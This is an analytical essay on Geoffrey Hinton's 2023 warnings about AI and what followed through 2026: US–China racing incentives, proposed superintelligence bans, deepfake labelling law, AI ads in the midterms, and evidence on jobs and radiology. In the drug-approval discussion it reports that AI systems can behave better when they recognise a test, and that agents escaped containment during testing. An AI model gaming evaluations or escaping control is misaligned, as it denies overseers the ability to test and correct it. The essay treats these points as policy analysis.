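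| **A races** | A +20, B −40 | A −20, B −20 |

Whatever B does, A gains 20 points by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and end up with −20, although both would prefer 0. The total risk is then 20 percent, the top of Hinton's range. Holding back becomes the better choice only if each racer adds more than 30 percentage points of risk, or if an agreement that both sides can check removes the fear that the other will cheat. Shared fear is therefore enough to make governments hold back if it is very strong, but otherwise they need inspections.

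Hinton's argument also depends on leaders seeing superintelligence as a threat to themselves. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." Trump presumably does not want machines to take over either, but someone who expects to control a superintelligence will see it as a prize.

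The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Jeffrey Ding, who studies the competition between the two countries, says in News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) that cooperation is harder when the countries lack a "harmonised view" of the problem. Chinese officials have more often worried about social stability and state security.

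Later efforts to cooperate have been modest. After Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended limiting the dialogue to an exchange of technical practices, well short of an arms-control treaty. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not sign, and the collaboration Hinton said "we will get" had barely begun between them three and a half years after the interview.

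### What Hinton asked for later

Three weeks after speaking to Sreenivasan, Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. The statement was consistent with what Hinton had said in the interview, since it did not commit anyone to slowing AI development.

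In August 2025 Hinton suggested that developers give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). A baby gets its way with a far more intelligent mother because she cares about it. In the 2023 interview Hinton had talked about keeping control of superintelligence, whereas this proposal was meant to let people survive without control. He did not know how to build such an instinct.

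That October he went further and signed a call, organised by the group behind the pause letter, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This is more drastic than the six-month pause he had called unrealistic, because it has no fixed time limit. It is also narrower, because it applies only to superintelligence, which most of the benefits he described to Sreenivasan do not require.

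On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke at a private briefing for senators of both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders, with whom he had discussed faked videos in 2023, convened it. The other speakers were Cotra and the physicist Max Tegmark, and none of the speakers came from the large AI companies. Hinton told *The Atlantic* afterwards that the senators had responded to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it. He wanted the government to have independent evaluators test AI models in a similar way. In 2023 he had left the problem of controlling superintelligence mainly to the companies' researchers.

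Drug approval is an imperfect model because an AI system, unlike a drug, can recognise a trial and behave better during it. A more serious problem is that approval before sale would have come too late for the agents of 2026, which escaped while their developers were still testing them. A bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a week after the briefing would deal with this by requiring companies to submit plans before development starts. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would also ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison.

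In October Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in a letter about the testing problem. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to keep a record of containment failures.

He continued to believe that AI will bring great benefits. He told *The Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that its purpose was not to stop people from developing things or getting rich from them. That description fits independent testing well, but it is hard to reconcile with a prohibition on superintelligence, which would be a brake, or with his wish two months later to slow everything down.

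### The wall in the fog

At the end of the interview, Sreenivasan asked Hinton whether he was optimistic. Hinton thought it foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic, because he could not predict what would happen more than about five years ahead, beyond 2028.

Fog looks like a wall because every 100 yards of it removes the same share of the remaining light. If a tenth of the light gets through 100 yards, only a hundredth gets through 200 and a thousandth through 300. Forecasts of fast growth fail in a similar way. Suppose one forecaster expects AI's abilities to double every year and another expects them to double every six months. Their forecasts differ by a factor of two after one year and by a factor of 32 after five.

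The image is a good argument against being sure either that machines will stay obedient or that they won't. It also undermines Hinton's own estimate of 10 to 20 percent, which covers decades that are mostly too far ahead to foresee. The estimate is better read as showing how little he can rule out.

In the same month, he said in KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023) that he had once thought AI with greater general intelligence than a person was 30 to 50 years away. He now thought it was "maybe only five years away", which also points to 2028. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that people had "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating. That again points to about 2028, so his estimate had barely moved.

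After the Senate briefing, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He was giving a deadline for legislation, not a date for a takeover. Such a deadline makes sense even when nobody can foresee what will happen, because a law has to be in force before the events it is meant to address. On the day of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections.

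## Faked media and lost jobs

Hinton expected countries to cooperate against a machine takeover because every government would lose from one. He found it "more difficult to see how you're going to get collaboration" on the other threats, according to PBS's transcript, since some people profit from a convincing fake or a smaller payroll. AI can also produce fakes and replace workers while doing what its users ask, so keeping it under control would not prevent either harm.

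On the *NewsHour*, Geoff Bennett had raised the common criticism that warnings about a takeover distract from misinformation, fraud and discrimination. According to Bennett and Cuevas, Hinton replied that he did not want to distract from those concerns and that people should work on them too. The threats also overlap, because if voters stop believing recordings, a government with evidence of a dangerous AI incident will struggle to convince them that it happened.

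### The counterfeit-money comparison

Hinton pointed out that printing counterfeit money is a serious offence, and so is passing on a note you know to be fake. He wanted similar rules for fake videos, voices and images, with ten years in prison for producing an AI video without labelling it as one.

In Hinton's native Britain, the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 sets a maximum sentence of ten years each for making a fake note to pass off as genuine and for knowingly passing one. The American maximum is 20 years. Both countries reserve these sentences for people who intend to deceive, a condition Hinton did not mention. Taken literally, his rule would send someone to prison for animating a photograph of a grandparent and forgetting to label it. He was probably speaking loosely, but a workable law would have to distinguish deception from ordinary editing. Counterfeiting law rarely faces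 this problem because few people have an innocent reason to make a realistic banknote.

His rule against passing on fakes would be harder to enforce. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone who shared a video knew it was fake, and as fakes improve, it becomes more believable that the person did not know.

Fake videos are also harder to check than counterfeit money. Money has one lawful issuer, and a central bank can compare a suspicious note with its own, but anyone may make a video, and nobody holds an official copy of what happened. A missing label doesn't show whether a video is real, since honest footage and dishonest fakes both lack one. Labeling some fakes may even make the others more believable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings.

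Hinton could reply that counterfeiting laws do not depend on forgers' cooperation either. They let the police act once they have traced a forger, and central banks have worked with the makers of copiers and image software, some of whose products detect banknotes and block copying. Companies that build video generators could likewise mark everything their systems produce, whatever the user intends. *Don't Bring an AI Detector to a Deepfake Fight* objects that such marks do nothing about systems that do not apply them, including most open-source models. That is a serious weakness against a determined propagandist, but many casual fakers would use a popular app.

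Sreenivasan doubted that governments had enough incentive to agree on rules, and wondered about "some sort of Geneva Convention". States signed a convention on counterfeit money in Geneva in 1929, a few years after Hungarian nationalists had forged French francs with official help. The convention required states to punish the forgery of foreign currency as severely as the forgery of their own. Every government had a currency to protect, but the incentive is weaker for videos, because a government may welcome fakes that damage a foreign rival.

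### Proving what is real

By October 2024, Hinton had changed his mind about labelling AI material. CKOM reported that he said at a lecture in Toronto that he had thought for a while it might work, but now found it "more plausible" to show that real material is real. For example, a political advertisement could carry a QR code leading to a website with the identical video. Viewers would then only need to know that the website was genuine.

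This gives a video something like an issuer, because viewers can check a candidate's website to see which videos the candidate released. The code would expose a fake passed off as the candidate's own campaign video. It would not help when a campaign fakes a video of its opponent and publishes it under its own name, because the code would lead to that campaign's website, where the video would match.

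UC Irvine's *Defeating Deepfakes at the Source* describes a project by other researchers to have smartphones attach cryptographic evidence of origin to photos and videos as they take them. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* explains a related technique, which uses a formula to turn any file into a short code, often 64 characters long. If someone alters the file, the formula gives a different code, so anyone can check a copy against the registered original.

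A social network will also change the code just by compressing the video. A genuine camera can also film a fake playing on a screen. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union doubts that authentication will be effective and worries about side effects, such as people dismissing real footage from a witness who has an old phone or needs to stay anonymous.

### Labelling law in late 2026

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require labels, an approach Hinton came to doubt. China required them for realistic synthetic media from January 2023, four months before he made his proposal on television. More detailed rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate content must add a hidden label to the file's data and, in many cases, a visible or audible one. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users. The rules leave punishment to existing laws.

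In the European Union, people and organisations that use AI professionally have had to disclose deepfakes since 2 August 2026. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the EU kept this date when it postponed other parts of its AI Act. Companies that build the generators must also mark their output so that software can detect it. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that a voluntary code combines digitally signed information in the file with an invisible watermark. Generators already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and the Act provides no prison sentences for missing labels.

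The United States has no federal requirement to label AI in political advertisements. The Express Tribune (2026) cites a count of 28 states with laws on such material, most of which require disclosure rather than ban it. Texas went further in 2019 with a law that, according to KEYT, provides up to a year in jail for making and publishing a deepfake within 30 days of an election, if the maker intended to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. These conditions protect the person with the family photograph, but they also allow a campaign to publish the same fake more than 30 days before the election.

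Free speech protections limit how far American states can restrict faked media. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated the First Amendment. A ten-year sentence for any unlabelled video would very probably fail for the same reason.

### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 congressional elections were the first in the United States with heavy spending on AI-generated ads. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting them, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the ads.

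The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, counted such ads during the campaign. The table combines figures from the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and from Gil's *$137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Ads Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Date of count | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads that disclosed AI |
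|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | about $20 million | 48 percent |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31 percent |
| Mid-October | 220 | over $137 million | 27 percent |

The true rate of disclosure was probably even lower, because the group looked for ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes labelled ads easier to find than unlabelled ones.

Many of the unlabelled ads may have been harmless. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage, such as a handshake, to imitating a candidate. In one ad from Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, a fake version of his opponent James Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue about God and gender.

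Another ad, from the committee that supports Republican Senate candidates, fits the counterfeit comparison less easily. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes how a fake Talarico recited social media posts that the real one had written. A banknote is either genuine or not, but this ad combined genuine words with a fake performance. Viewers would learn from a label that Talarico had not made the recording, but not whether he had written the posts.

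Even where the law requires disclosure, a campaign may not provide it. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a video from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, that shows AI-generated versions of his opponent, Kathy Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The small print states that Blakeman's campaign paid for the video but does not mention AI, although New York requires that disclosure. The state's Democrats filed a complaint in August.

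Companies seem to disclose even less than politicians. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports on a study of Facebook and Instagram advertising by 509 brands. Resemble AI, which ran the study, sells deepfake detection and so benefits from alarming results, and its software may have flagged some genuine material. Even if half of the flagged files were genuine, only about one in a thousand of the rest would have carried a disclosure.

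Hinton had told Sreenivasan that labelling would be hard to achieve because "some politicians would like to lose democracy". The midterm figures don't show such a motive. A candidate who only wants to win has enough reason to leave out a label that makes an attack less convincing. This is a bigger obstacle to Hinton's proposal than a few would-be autocrats, since every election has candidates who want to win. However, politicians in more than half the states had voted for some kind of restriction.

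Republicans relied on the ads most. Democrats won both houses of Congress, the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), though Republicans might have done worse without the ads. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that fakes can influence even voters who recognise them. He also worried that people would decide not to believe anything, which labels on fakes would not fix.

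### Cambridge Analytica and Facebook

Hinton supported his fear of faked media with two examples from 2016. He said it was "fairly clear" that organisations like Cambridge Analytica had influenced Britain's vote to leave the European Union by "pumping out fake news". He called it "very clear" that somebody had manipulated Facebook to affect that year's American election.

His first example is probably wrong. Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that had obtained data about millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), investigated it for three years and examined 42 computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents. The regulator concluded that the company had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond early enquiries about UK Independence Party data. It also found evidence that the company's staff were concerned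 about their leaders' claims of influence.

Byline Times (2020) objected that Brexit supporters were presenting the regulator's letter, which was limited in scope, as proof that nobody had done anything wrong. The complaint is fair, since several senior figures had refused interviews and the regulator had earlier fined two Leave campaigns. AggregateIQ, a Canadian company associated with Cambridge Analytica, also targeted Facebook ads for the main Leave campaign. But placing targeted ads is different from spreading fake news, and the letter contains no estimate of whether the ads changed any votes.

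Hinton was right that Facebook was manipulated in 2016. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, posed as American activists on the site, and Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people may have seen its material. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter, where the agency was also active, by combining survey answers with data on what the same people could have seen there. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the agency's accounts, and the researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Nobody has shown that the Facebook material changed votes either. Its effect could have been different from Twitter's, though, and even a very small one might have mattered, because about 78,000 votes in three states decided the election.

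Both examples also predate generative AI. People wrote the Russian posts, so this kind of manipulation did not require AI, although AI has since made it cheaper.

### Lost jobs and who gains

Hinton said that in a decent society it would be great if AI took over people's jobs, because "everything got more productive and everyone was better off". He saw a danger that it would make the rich richer and the poor poorer, which he blamed on how people organise society.

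Suppose AI lets five clerks do the work of ten. If the firm dismisses five and keeps their wages as profit, the owners gain what those clerks lose. If it keeps all ten at full pay for half the hours, the clerks gain free time and the owners gain nothing. Productivity doubles in both cases. Whether jobs disappear is therefore a separate question from who receives the gains, and most of the evidence from 2026 concerns only job losses.

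In an August 2026 study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In 2025 they had put the gap at 13 percent, using records from the payroll company ADP. The gap also widens when employment grows elsewhere, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19 percent of these jobs.

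French evidence is similar. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Employers who need fewer people can stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which hurts those looking for a first job. In November, however, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline. One possible cause is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared.

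These studies don't show who has received the gains from AI, so they cannot confirm or refute Hinton's main worry. By September 2025 he was more definite about it, telling the *Financial Times* that AI would create massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits, and again blaming the economic system. The 2026 studies found nothing on that scale. In 2024 he had also told the BBC that he had recommended a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to people in Downing Street, which would address the distribution of money even if the jobs never returned.

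### The radiology forecast

Hinton admitted to Sreenivasan that AI for reading scans was arriving "slightly slower than I expected," which understated one of his best-known mistakes. In November 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The five years had ended 18 months before the interview.

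By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Steve Lohr in the *New York Times*. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, they would have made a shortage worse.

Hinton was more accurate about the technology than about the job of a radiologist. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists with AI support detected 29 percent more cancers than those without it, and the number of readings fell by 44 percent. But radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, and hospitals may order more scans when reading them becomes quicker.

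Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and expected most radiologists to work with AI, which is a much smaller claim than saying that medical schools should stop training them.
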